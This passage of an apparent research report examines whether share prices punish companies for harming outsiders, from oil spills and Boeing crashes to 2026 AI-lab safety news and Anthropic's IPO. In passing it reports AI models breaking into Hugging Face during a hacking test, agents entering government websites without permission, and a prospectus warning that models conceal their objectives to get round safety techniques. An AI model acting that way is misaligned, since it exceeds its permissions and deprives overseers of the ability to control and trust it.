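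Baron and Xiong could detect that bank shareholders neglected risk because those shareholders lost money after credit booms. Researchers cannot run that test on a disaster with no past cases, and if the disaster were human extinction, they could not run it afterward either.

Reactions to news can help show whether investors had ignored a danger or judged it unlikely. Those who had already weighed it should adjust prices modestly when they learn a little more, while those who had never thought about it should react suddenly, and to information that was already available. Finer found some signs of this difference in 1962 prices. Among larger companies, the price gap between big-city firms and others soon closed, but it lasted among smaller ones. One possible reason is that investors had already considered where the large companies were, but looked up the small companies' addresses only after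 Kennedy's speech, although annual reports had listed them for years.

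## Do share prices punish companies for harming outsiders?

No AI lab has caused a catastrophe, but researchers have measured how much shareholders lost when companies in other industries spilled oil, poisoned their neighbors or sold aircraft that crashed. Investors tend to punish a company heavily for cheating the people it does business with, but when it harms strangers, its market value usually falls by little more than the amount investors expect courts and regulators to make it pay.

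### Customers and strangers

Most of this research uses event studies, which measure how much value a company loses in the days around the news. Researchers subtract the fines and compensation the company has to pay from that loss. If the shares lose £100 million in value and the fines and compensation come to £20 million, the remaining £80 million is the reputational loss. It reflects business that investors expect the company to lose, or to keep only on worse terms.

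Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, used this method on American companies that broke environmental laws. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with known fines for 148. The summary puts the average fall in share price at 1.69 percent when the first news was an allegation and 1.58 percent when it was a formal charge.

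Legal penalties account for most of the loss in share value. They averaged 2.26 percent of the company's market value in the cases with penalty data, while the average share loss across all kinds of first report was 0.62 percent. Excluding cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the share loss was reputational, too little to distinguish from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines lost more value, but the type of harm made no difference.

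Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study on newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell less than in the earlier data. Fines had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value. If fines account for nearly all the discipline polluters face, that discipline has weakened.

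The effect of American cases on share prices is hard to measure because the news comes out over years, through an investigation, charges, a settlement and private lawsuits. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying Britain, where regulators used to announce a case only once, after setting the fine, and investors almost never sued afterwards. From 341 cases between 2001 and January 2011, they kept 40 that involved listed companies and had no leaks or other news that could confuse the result.

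In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had harmed its customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products. These companies' shares fell by an average of 2.62 percent over three days. In the other 14, the victims didn't trade with the company, as when a bank failed to guard against money laundering. Shares in those companies rose by 0.24 percent, which is not statistically different from zero. Over the whole sample, reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines.

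The 14 cases are weaker evidence than they look because seven were failures to report transactions properly. Those failures hurt nobody in particular, so they show little about how investors would react if a company injured many strangers. The American pollution study is better evidence of that. Armour and colleagues also suggest that the small rise might reflect investors' relief that regulators had found nothing worse.

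By contrast, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that when companies falsified their accounts, the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

The usual explanation is that only people who trade with a company can take their business away. A customer who learns that a bank sold her a bad product can switch banks, and an investor who learns that the accounts were false will pay less for the company's next shares. A family living downstream from a chemical plant probably buys nothing from it, so the family has to rely on courts and regulators. Armour and colleagues therefore argued on the economics site VoxEU that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

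Flammer (2013) offers some evidence against this. American companies' shares fell significantly on news that they had harmed the environment, and Flammer argues that a good environmental record helps a company compete, which would make harm costly even without fines. But Karpoff and colleagues also found that shares fell, and the falls alone can't show which explanation is right.

### What accidents cost shareholders

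*How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examines 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3 percent of their market value in two days. A column on the same research, *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, 2010), puts the extra loss at $164 million for each death or serious injury and around $1 billion for a release of toxic chemicals.

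Toxic releases hurt share prices more as time passed. Six months after an explosion, companies that had released something toxic had lost about 12 percentage points more than companies that hadn't. This estimate is rough because many other things move a share price over six months, but it is the best evidence in these studies that harming outsiders can be expensive. Laguna and Capelle-Blancard suggest that investors were slow to react because they didn't yet know the legal consequences.

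Companies with bad safety and environmental records lost more share value after an accident than others did. If investors had already marked those companies down, an accident should have surprised them less and moved the price less. Investors seem not to have used the bad records as a warning, although they may also have expected courts to be harsher with repeat offenders.

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. By April 30 BP had lost about $25 billion, or 12 percent of its market value. According to Laguna and Capelle-Blancard, the largest drop came after April 28, when the authorities declared the spill nationally significant and President Obama made clear that BP would have to pay for the response and cleanup.

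*Did BP Pay a Reputational Penalty for the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill?* (Engelen, 2018) reports that BP had lost a third of its market value by the time it closed the leak. If $25 billion was 12 percent of BP's value before the spill, a third was roughly $70 billion. BP later paid more than $60 billion in fines and settlements, so legal costs could explain most of the fall. This comparison is rough because BP paid over many years and nobody in 2010 knew the total.

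McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022), in *Penalties for industrial accidents*, compared BP with a "synthetic" company, a weighted mix of other brands whose reputations had closely tracked BP's before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. On a scale from −100 to +100, BP's reputation fell about 50 points below the synthetic company's and was still about 15 points below it at the end of 2017. But they found no significant decline in BP's share returns one to seven years after the spill. In The Regulatory Review's *Stock Markets Fail to Punish Firms that Cause Harm* (2022), they conclude that investors imposed no discernible penalty on BP.

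That conclusion goes too far, because shareholders who lose a third of their investment and then earn ordinary returns are still a third poorer than they would have been. It seems more likely that investors priced in BP's bill within a few months, and that the public's lasting dislike of the company cost shareholders little more. Gasoline is much the same whoever sells it, and few drivers choose a filling station by its owner's safety record.

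A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, both because of the same flight-control software. After the second crash Boeing lost nearly $29 billion in market value, which Airport Technology attributed to possible lasting damage to its reputation and the unknown costs of grounding the planes and updating the software. These are mostly commercial costs rather than court awards. Most of the dead were passengers, and passengers are customers of Boeing's customers, so they had some power to take their business elsewhere. Global Finance's *Boeing Crashes Its Growth Model* reports that the Indonesian airline Garuda canceled 49 of the planes, worth about $5 billion, because passengers were asking about them.

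Investors reacted late here too. Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin (2021), in *Guilt through association*, found that shares of airlines that flew only Boeing planes responded more strongly to the second crash than to the first, although both crashes involved the same faulty design.

In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its owner, Tepco, lost around 90 percent of its market value within about three months. Compensation and cleanup cost far more than the company had been worth, and the Japanese state took majority control in 2012. Liability explains most of the fall in market value, but shareholders could lose no more than the value of their shares.

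The accident also affected the share prices of other companies. *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices* shows that, among Japan's other electric utilities, which the accident had not directly damaged, the shares of those that owned nuclear plants fell more sharply than the shares of those that didn't. Investors had either learned something about the danger of nuclear power or begun to expect the government to close plants. American nuclear utilities' shares also fell after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and lenders then demanded a higher premium from all American electric utilities, according to earlier research cited in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster* (2012).

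### Did the losses make anyone safer?

A loss that comes after an accident can still prevent accidents if managers expect it. Suppose BP's managers had thought there was a 1 percent chance each year of a spill that would cost shareholders $70 billion. The shareholders' expected loss would have been $700 million a year, enough to justify a lot of spending on safer wells.

BP's record suggests that its managers didn't reason this way, or thought the chance was much smaller. One of the 64 explosions in Capelle-Blancard and Laguna's sample was at a BP refinery in Texas in 2005, five years before the spill. BP had also argued against stricter American rules for offshore drilling, saying the voluntary system was good enough. After the spill, a White House commission blamed BP and two of its contractors for a series of cost-cutting decisions. It called the root causes "systemic" and warned that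 such an accident could happen again without major reform, according to *Conflicts*, an article on oil exploration and water.

McGuire and colleagues found no fall in other oil companies' returns, so those companies' managers got no warning from the market. Chevron and others still founded a company to contain future spills, and the industry's main American association improved its safety standards. But the companies' annual reports for 2010 described little beyond reviews of their own safety systems.

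Earlier disasters led to larger changes. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required new tankers to have double hulls. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the chemical industry set up a joint safety program called Responsible Care. McGuire and colleagues think the oil industry did less after 2010 because BP's disgrace didn't spread to its rivals. If so, an industry acts together when the public can't tell its members apart, and a fall in one company's share price isn't enough to make the others act.

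Aviation is the best evidence for the opposite view. Passengers care about safety, investigators usually find out why a plane crashed, and flying is extremely safe, with one death for every 16.3 million flight hours according to an official American estimate cited by Cioroianu and colleagues. Investors may react even when nobody dies. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) examines eight nonfatal incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell, and those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose. Airline shares as a whole didn't move, but airlines with poor safety records or mostly Boeing fleets lost value.

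This is close to how market discipline should work, since investors separated risky companies from safer ones and acted on small failures. But regulators also certify every aircraft design and oversee how airlines operate, so it is hard to say how much of the safety record is due to shareholders. Investor pressure also didn't fix Boeing. About five years after the $29 billion loss, an audit of 737 MAX production found 33 failures in 89 tests.

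Part of the reason may be that Boeing's customers could not easily switch suppliers. WHDH's *Boeing takes hit to its reputation after 2 plane crashes* reported that some analysts expected few cancellations because the orders were long-term contracts and only Airbus made a comparable plane.

### Liability and the freedom to leave

Across these cases, shareholders lost money when someone could make the company pay for the harm, as with BP, or when its customers could leave and had a reason to, as with the British companies that mistreated their customers. Power companies that pollute may meet neither condition. Foroughi (2024), in *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector*, found that their electricity prices and revenues generally rose after a violation while their operating income was unaffected, so households that can't change supplier were helping to pay for the cleanup.

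AI customers can leave more easily than Boeing's. Several labs sell similar models, and users know whose model they are using, so a lab whose model leaks data or ruins its customers' work should expect to lose business. Whether customers would leave after a catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. If terrorists used a model to design a pathogen, an accounting firm would still find the model just as useful and might keep using it, as drivers stayed with BP. If a model escaped its developer's control, customers would have reason to fear for themselves, and the lab would be in Boeing's position. A government might also shut down every lab, including careful ones. That risk would give labs a reason to watch one another, but it would weaken each lab's reward for being safer than its rivals.

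Share prices discourage companies from harming outsiders only if the companies are liable for the harm, and an AI lab probably wouldn't be held liable for a catastrophe. When the Deepwater Horizon well leaked in 2010, BP was clearly responsible and had decades of oil income to pay with. After an attack that used AI, it may be impossible to prove which model helped the attacker, and a court might blame the attacker alone.

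A lab that clearly caused an AI accident on the scale of Deepwater Horizon might well be punished as BP was. The $60 billion that BP paid is about 5 percent of the $1.25 trillion at which investors valued OpenAI in its latest funding round. But the damages from a disaster that killed millions of people would exceed anything a lab could pay, and courts could not collect the rest.

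## How have share prices moved on safety and governance news about AI labs?

Most of the research on spills and fines uses event studies, which work only if the news came as a surprise and nothing else affected the company that day.

Suppose a share usually moves twice as much as the market. If it falls 3.4 percent on a day when the market falls 0.5 percent, researchers attribute 1 percentage point of the fall to the market and the other 2.4 to the news.

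Share-price reactions are hard to measure for frontier labs because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not traded on a stock exchange before 2026. Investors who wanted exposure to them bought shares in listed companies that owned part of them, such as Microsoft and SoftBank, or supplied them, such as the chip designer Nvidia.

News about a lab has only a diluted effect on its owner's share price. If a stake in a lab makes up 5 percent of the owner's value, a 20 percent fall in the lab's value should lower the owner's shares by 1 percent, and shares often move that much on ordinary days. Microsoft's shares slipped when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but Microsoft's price depends mostly on its other businesses. Suppliers' share prices are a worse guide. Nvidia earns more when labs train bigger models, so its shares could rise on news that a lab was being reckless.

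### The call for a slowdown

In the second week of September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, responded that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). That same week, Anthropic reported that some people had used its Claude models for weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud.

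On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that within six to 12 months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents in taking over the entire internet. Altman and Musk agreed that a slowdown was needed. President Trump played down the danger and said the United States had to stay ahead of China.

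*AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) gives closing prices for Monday, September 14, and *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026) adds detail on chip companies. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) gives figures for the big cloud companies, but only for morning trading. *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (金融界, 2026) covers the computer security companies and Corning.

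| Company or index | Connection to AI | Move on September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Owns a large stake in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Corning | Makes optical fiber for data centers | −13.7% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 30 chip companies, all of which fell | −5.9% |
| Marvell, Intel, Broadcom, AMD | Make or design chips | −7.3%, −5.6%, −4.8%, −4.4% |
| Nvidia | Designs most of the chips that train AI models | −3.4% |
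| SpaceX | Owns xAI | −2% |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Build data centers, and own labs or stakes in them | Almost +2%, +1.6%, +1.4% (morning) |
| Amazon | Builds data centers and owns part of Anthropic | −1.6% (morning) |
| Autodesk, Intuit, Adobe | Sell software that AI might replace | +7.8%, +5.5%, +5.3% |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Sell computer security | +13.9%, +13.1% |
| S&P 500 | 500 large American companies | −0.5% |

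Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the split between chip companies and their customers to Roytburg. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centers. If progress slows, they can stop building and earn money from the ones they already have. Their revenue could keep growing while their spending dropped, but Nvidia and other suppliers would lose sales.

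Other analysts doubted that spending was at risk. Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and others would use the time to catch up. The research firm Bernstein said slower development need not mean less investment in computing, according to 金融界. Luria himself wasn't sure the slowdown was real, since no lab had announced that it would stop training.

Share prices reflect the chance of a slowdown, so the size of the falls gives a rough idea of how much more likely investors thought one had become. If a real industry-wide slowdown would cut the value of chip companies by 40 percent, the 5.9 percent drop in the chip index would mean that investors had raised the probability of one by about 15 percentage points.

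That assumes the slowdown call caused the whole drop, but other things happened that day. Oil prices rose after an attack shut down an important Saudi pipeline. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years, and traders put the odds that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week at about 92 percent. Higher rates hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, as many AI companies' do. 金融界 also mentions disappointing news from Bank of America. But higher interest rates and oil prices don't easily explain why software shares rose while chip shares fell, so the slowdown call is the most likely cause of that split.

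SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret. Altman had said over the weekend that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, which delayed SoftBank's chance to sell its OpenAI shares on an open market. SoftBank had borrowed heavily to buy those shares. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was due to repay $25.9 billion of an earlier loan the next day and was meeting investors about selling another $10 billion to $20 billion of bonds. News of the $11.87 billion loan broke on the same Monday, but it should have reassured shareholders because SoftBank had asked for only $10 billion. The listing delay probably mattered more, and it was partly a safety decision, since Altman gave concern about safety as one of his reasons.

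### Caution or danger?

Investors learned from Amodei's essay both that the danger might be close and that a slowdown had become more likely. Share prices moved in a way that fits a reaction to the likelier slowdown much better than a reaction to the danger.

The S&P 500 fell by half a percent, but more of its companies rose than fell. If investors had come to expect a catastrophe that most people would survive, nearly every company should have lost value, because such a disaster would hurt the whole economy. If they had come to expect extinction, the companies with the most distant profits should have fallen furthest, but software companies, which investors also value largely for future growth, went up.

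Bond yields also barely moved over the day. The ten-year yield closed at 4.98 percent, compared with 4.96 percent on Friday, after coming down from its morning high as oil prices eased. By the standard rule, an extra 1 percent yearly chance of extinction should add about a percentage point to interest rates, so a rise of 0.02 points leaves very little to attribute to extinction risk. A greater fear of disasters that people survive would push yields down, however, and could hide a small effect.

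The timing also suggests this. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate were public the week before, but the worldwide drop came only after the heads of the largest labs said they wanted to go slower. Choe writes that AI shares had already been under pressure for some time because investors worried that their prices were too high.

Computer security companies may be an exception. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 13 percent, perhaps because investors expected AI to make cyberattacks more common and companies to spend more on defense. If so, investors did price a danger that day, but as extra income for security companies rather than as a cost to the labs. Security companies may also have risen for the same reason as other software companies, because a slowdown would delay competition from AI.

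Investors may have sold chip shares partly because Amodei convinced them that the danger was real and that governments would therefore step in, which would make the effects of danger and caution on share prices hard to separate. But it would also mean that danger affects prices only when it threatens sales. The companies that lost the most were suppliers whose own conduct nobody was questioning, and no lab lost value for being less careful than another.

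SoftBank lost a tenth of its value that Monday after Altman joined Amodei in calling for caution. Lab executives could conclude from the drop that such calls can cost their business partners a great deal of money, which is close to the reverse of market discipline.

But the gains at Alphabet and Microsoft complicate this lesson. Both own large stakes in labs, and Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, so investors who thought a slowdown would ruin labs should have sold shares in both companies. If every lab slowed down, these companies could spend less without losing customers to a faster rival, the main drawback of slowing down alone, so investors may dislike caution much less when all the labs are cautious. Meta's gain fits both Luria's view that the big spenders would save money and Ives's view that Meta could catch up with labs that slowed down, so it doesn't settle the matter.

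The market as a whole also recovered quickly. By September 28 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, was 1.9 percent above its level before Amodei's essay.

### Other dates

Most other safety and governance news in 2026 produced no share move that anyone could clearly attribute to it. Anthropic and OpenAI were private for almost all of the year, and the news often coincided with larger economic shocks.

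| Date | News | Share move | What else could explain prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models | Not measurable for Anthropic, which had no listed shares | Amazon and Alphabet owned stakes, but most of their value lies elsewhere |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | None reported | SoftBank had already dropped steeply on July 17 |
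| September 14 | Altman and Musk back Amodei's call for a slowdown | Chip index −5.9%, SoftBank −10.7% | Oil, bond yields, an expected rate rise, OpenAI's listing delay |
| September 28 | OpenAI holds back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, having paused training of its most advanced models the week before | Nasdaq −0.9%, Nvidia +1.7%, but probably before the news was out | Bond yields, war in the Middle East, an Nvidia share buyback |
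| November 5 | No single piece of safety news | Nasdaq −5.5% | Worries about financing and returns on AI spending, the midterm elections |
| November 24 | Axios reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI staff think their strongest models can't be released safely | No reliable measure | Anthropic had traded for only three days before |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI say they have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Stock exchanges closed for the weekend | Shares had already fallen on December 4 |

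The break-in at Hugging Face was a good test of whether investors care about danger, because it showed that a lab could lose control of its models but at the time had done OpenAI little harm. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models attacked the company during a test of their hacking skills, and that OpenAI disclosed this on a Tuesday, during the trading week. No share move was reported, which suggests that investors didn't think the incident mattered much. This is weak evidence, because reporters seldom write about a 1 percent dip in Microsoft shares, so a small reaction might have gone unnoticed.

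SoftBank's share price fall during trading on September 14 was its steepest since July 17, which was four days before OpenAI explained the break-in. The chip index's drop was its largest since July 1. Falls of this size had therefore happened twice that summer without any involvement from Amodei, so a market reaction would have to be larger to stand out.

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. The article mentions no effect on share prices. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) appeared at 6:34 p.m. New York time, more than two hours after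 the stock market closed, so that day's prices probably don't reflect the delay.

The declines in share prices could reflect earlier news about OpenAI's agents, but market reports disagreed about the cause. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) attributed them to the war between the United States and Iran and to a rogue OpenAI model that had attacked the United Nations. *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (Xinhua, 2026) attributed them to higher oil prices and a ten-year bond yield that had reached 5.25 percent, its highest since 2007. Nvidia, which should be sensitive to any fear about AI, rose after its board approved another $150 billion of share buybacks.

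Boeing's shares fell almost 7 percent on the same day because the company had disclosed a software fault that affected landings in its 737 Max. Shareholders lost money even though the fault had hurt no one, since airlines could demand repairs and regulators could ground the planes. OpenAI's agents had also misbehaved without hurting anyone, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares for investors to sell.

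### The autumn sell-off

AI shares fell much further in the autumn than they had on September 14. On the morning of October 15, the chip index dropped 3.6 percent to its lowest level in nearly a month (24/7 Wall St., *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level*, 2026), although the chipmaker TSMC had just announced 41 percent revenue growth. The worst day was November 5, when the Nasdaq lost 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Over October and November, the chip index lost a quarter of its value.

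Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance themselves and whether their spending would pay off. Investors also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, the closest of these concerns to a governance matter, would slow the construction of data centers. All of these worries were about losing money rather than about catastrophe.

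The Nasdaq fell about ten times as far on November 5 as it had on September 14. Investors can clearly penalize AI companies for risks, but they reacted most strongly to the risks of unpaid debts and disappointing profits. Such a sell-off may still slow the labs by making funding scarcer, but it would slow careful and careless labs alike, so it gives none of them a reason to be more careful.

On November 24, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models that were hard to control. The report is a weak test of how investors react, even though Anthropic had been listed since November 19. An event study needs months of earlier trading to establish how a share usually moves with the market, and Anthropic had three days. A newly listed share also swings a lot while investors work out what the company is worth.

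The cryptography statement came out on Saturday, December 5. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography and trades at weekends, fell sharply, according to the financial news site Bloomingbit. Investors can therefore price in a danger from AI within hours when it threatens something they own. But the loss fell on Bitcoin holders, who had no say over the research.

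### Two statistical studies

Share price moves on a single day are easy to misread, so researchers have averaged over many days. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) asks whether shares that are more exposed to news about AI risk earn higher returns. If they do, investors are demanding a reward for bearing that risk.

Shen started with 387,051 articles that The Wall Street Journal published from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a word for risk, such as "danger" or "threat". These made up 0.31 percent of the Journal's articles in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025. Shen then used a statistical model to sort them into 18 themes by which words tended to appear together, discarded four themes that had little to do with AI risk, and matched the other 14 with seven categories of harm from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalog of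 AI risks.

This produced a daily measure of the Journal's coverage of each category. Shen estimated how each listed American company's shares moved when coverage unexpectedly increased, then tested whether the most sensitive shares had higher returns the following month.

Only the misinformation category had a reliable effect. Companies whose shares did well when coverage in that category increased earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points a month more (about 6 or 7 points a year) than companies whose shares did badly, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The result held in all 30 versions of one of the main tests.

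The label is misleading, however. Shen found that when the measure peaked, the Journal was mostly covering policy news, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders on AI, and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. Shen interprets the measure as tracking how clear AI policy is. On this reading, companies that invest heavily do well when the rules become clearer and badly when they don't, so investors want higher returns for holding them. This fits September 14 well, when investors also reacted to what might happen to investment.

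The study provides almost no evidence about catastrophe. One of its seven categories covers AI safety and system failures, but none of the 14 themes matched it, so Shen couldn't test it. Shen did test the category for malicious use, which includes autonomous weapons, and found no reliable effect. The data also end in December 2025, before all the events in the table above.

Shen's method could miss a danger that investors had taken into account, so finding no extra return doesn't prove that they overlooked it. Suppose a lab has a 1 percent chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost it a fifth of its value. Investors should pay a little less for its shares, to cover an expected loss of 0.2 percent a year. But someone who holds hundreds of companies won't demand an extra return for the uncertainty, because one lawsuit hardly affects the whole portfolio. Shen expected AI failures to carry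 no extra return for this reason, because so far they have mostly affected particular systems and their users.

Björkegren studied model releases instead of news coverage. The earlier finding that bond yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones is based on a window of 15 trading days before and after each release. With 47 releases in under three years, many windows overlap, so Björkegren used a regression that can attribute one day's price change to several releases. To check whether the results could be due to chance, he repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates.

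Open releases matter for safety because nobody can recall a downloaded model, and users can remove its safeguards. If investors worried about this, AI companies' shares might fall around open releases. For releases in 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Once Björkegren included the 2025 releases, the difference disappeared or reversed for some of these companies, and many of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

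Competition would explain such a fall at least as well as danger would, because a free model takes customers from companies that charge for theirs. Investors can also be slow to notice a release. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in value on January 27, 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model. Commentators attributed the loss to worries that the model meant labs would need fewer chips.

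The bond results don't look like a response to danger either. Yields moved no differently after releases of stronger models than after releases of weaker ones, and no differently when a release led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Investors who feared powerful AI should have reacted most to the most powerful models.

### What discipline would look like in share prices

The clearest sign that investors penalize a lab for taking risks would be that lab losing value relative to the others on news that it had been careless. If testers found that Anthropic's latest model could help design a pathogen, and its shares fell 6 percent while Alphabet's and Nvidia's hardly moved, investors would be marking Anthropic down for its own risk. If all three fell 6 percent, investors would more likely be expecting new rules or a slowdown. Investors made this kind of distinction in 2024, when Boeing's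 shares fell after a series of incidents and Airbus's rose.

The news would also have to come without a lawsuit, fine or lost contract. The share-price penalty should be larger for rare, severe failures than for common, mild ones, because annoyed customers are enough to explain a reaction to the mild ones.

Rewards for caution are harder to identify. When a lab holds back a model, investors learn that the lab is careful, but also that the model has a serious flaw, so a fall in the share price could be a reaction to the flaw. A clearer test would be for a lab to announce longer testing for all its future models when none had known problems. If its shares then held steady or rose relative to its rivals', investors would be at least tolerating caution.

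Even if investors did punish labs for taking risks, the effect on share prices would be hard to detect in a single case. As in the earlier example, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that destroys the company lowers its share price by only about 3 percent. A share with annual volatility of 50 percent typically moves about 3 percent in a day, so it falls by at least that much on roughly one day in six from ordinary fluctuation. Researchers would need something like 20 such events, each a serious safety failure, to see an average effect clearly.

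They would also need more than one lab to compare. That will be difficult until OpenAI is listed too, because Anthropic's closest listed rivals are parts of much larger companies.

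## Do funding rounds and listings reward caution or speed?

Share prices respond to many things at once. A company's first public share sale is a cleaner test in one respect, because in the United States the company has to describe its risks in a prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before anyone buys. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and sold the shares just over three weeks later.

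### What Anthropic told buyers

Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Many are standard, such as competition and regulation. But Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

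Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could introduce flaws into the next model, because Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so the company may become worse at measuring how aligned they are. It also warned that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which would leave victims to bear any losses Anthropic couldn't pay.

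Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that the company won't slow down on its own, because it thinks a slowdown has to cover the whole industry. That could partly reassure an investor who feared that Anthropic's caution would cost money.

### The sale and the first two weeks

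Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest IPO on record (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The final total of $93.5 billion is 15 percent higher, which matches the usual size of the underwriters' option to buy extra shares.

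Anthropic's share price then swung widely. *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the first day, and *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (Venema, 2026) covers the second. Later prices come from two digests on the news site AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026), and from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*.

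| Date | Anthropic's share price | The wider market |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | Nasdaq Composite down 2.3% |
| November 20 | Closed at $88.91 | Nasdaq Composite down 1,261 points, more than 5% |
| Week of November 23 | Fell as low as $73.85 | Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, up 5.8% on Monday |
| November 30 | Closed at $106.45, up 15.9% | Technology shares recovering from the sell-off |
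| December 3 | Closed at $121.04, up 8% | Nasdaq says Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 |
| December 4 | Up 4.1%, to about $126 | Nasdaq Composite down 2.4% |

At $126, the shares were 52 percent above the offer price and the company was worth about $2.3 trillion, calculated the same way as the $1.5 trillion figure. The first-day gain of 17 percent was unremarkable, since new American listings have gained an average of nearly 20 percent on their first day since 1980.

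Some demand for Anthropic's shares doesn't depend on investors' opinion of the company. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 may buy roughly $6 billion of the shares when Anthropic joins the index on December 21, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

### Why the warnings didn't deter buyers

Investors may have dismissed the warnings as routine. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. The warnings also weren't new, since Amodei had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The State of AI, a website, argues that the filing deserved more weight than such remarks. Talk of existential risk had helped Anthropic market itself as the careful lab, whereas share buyers can sue a company over statements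 in its prospectus.

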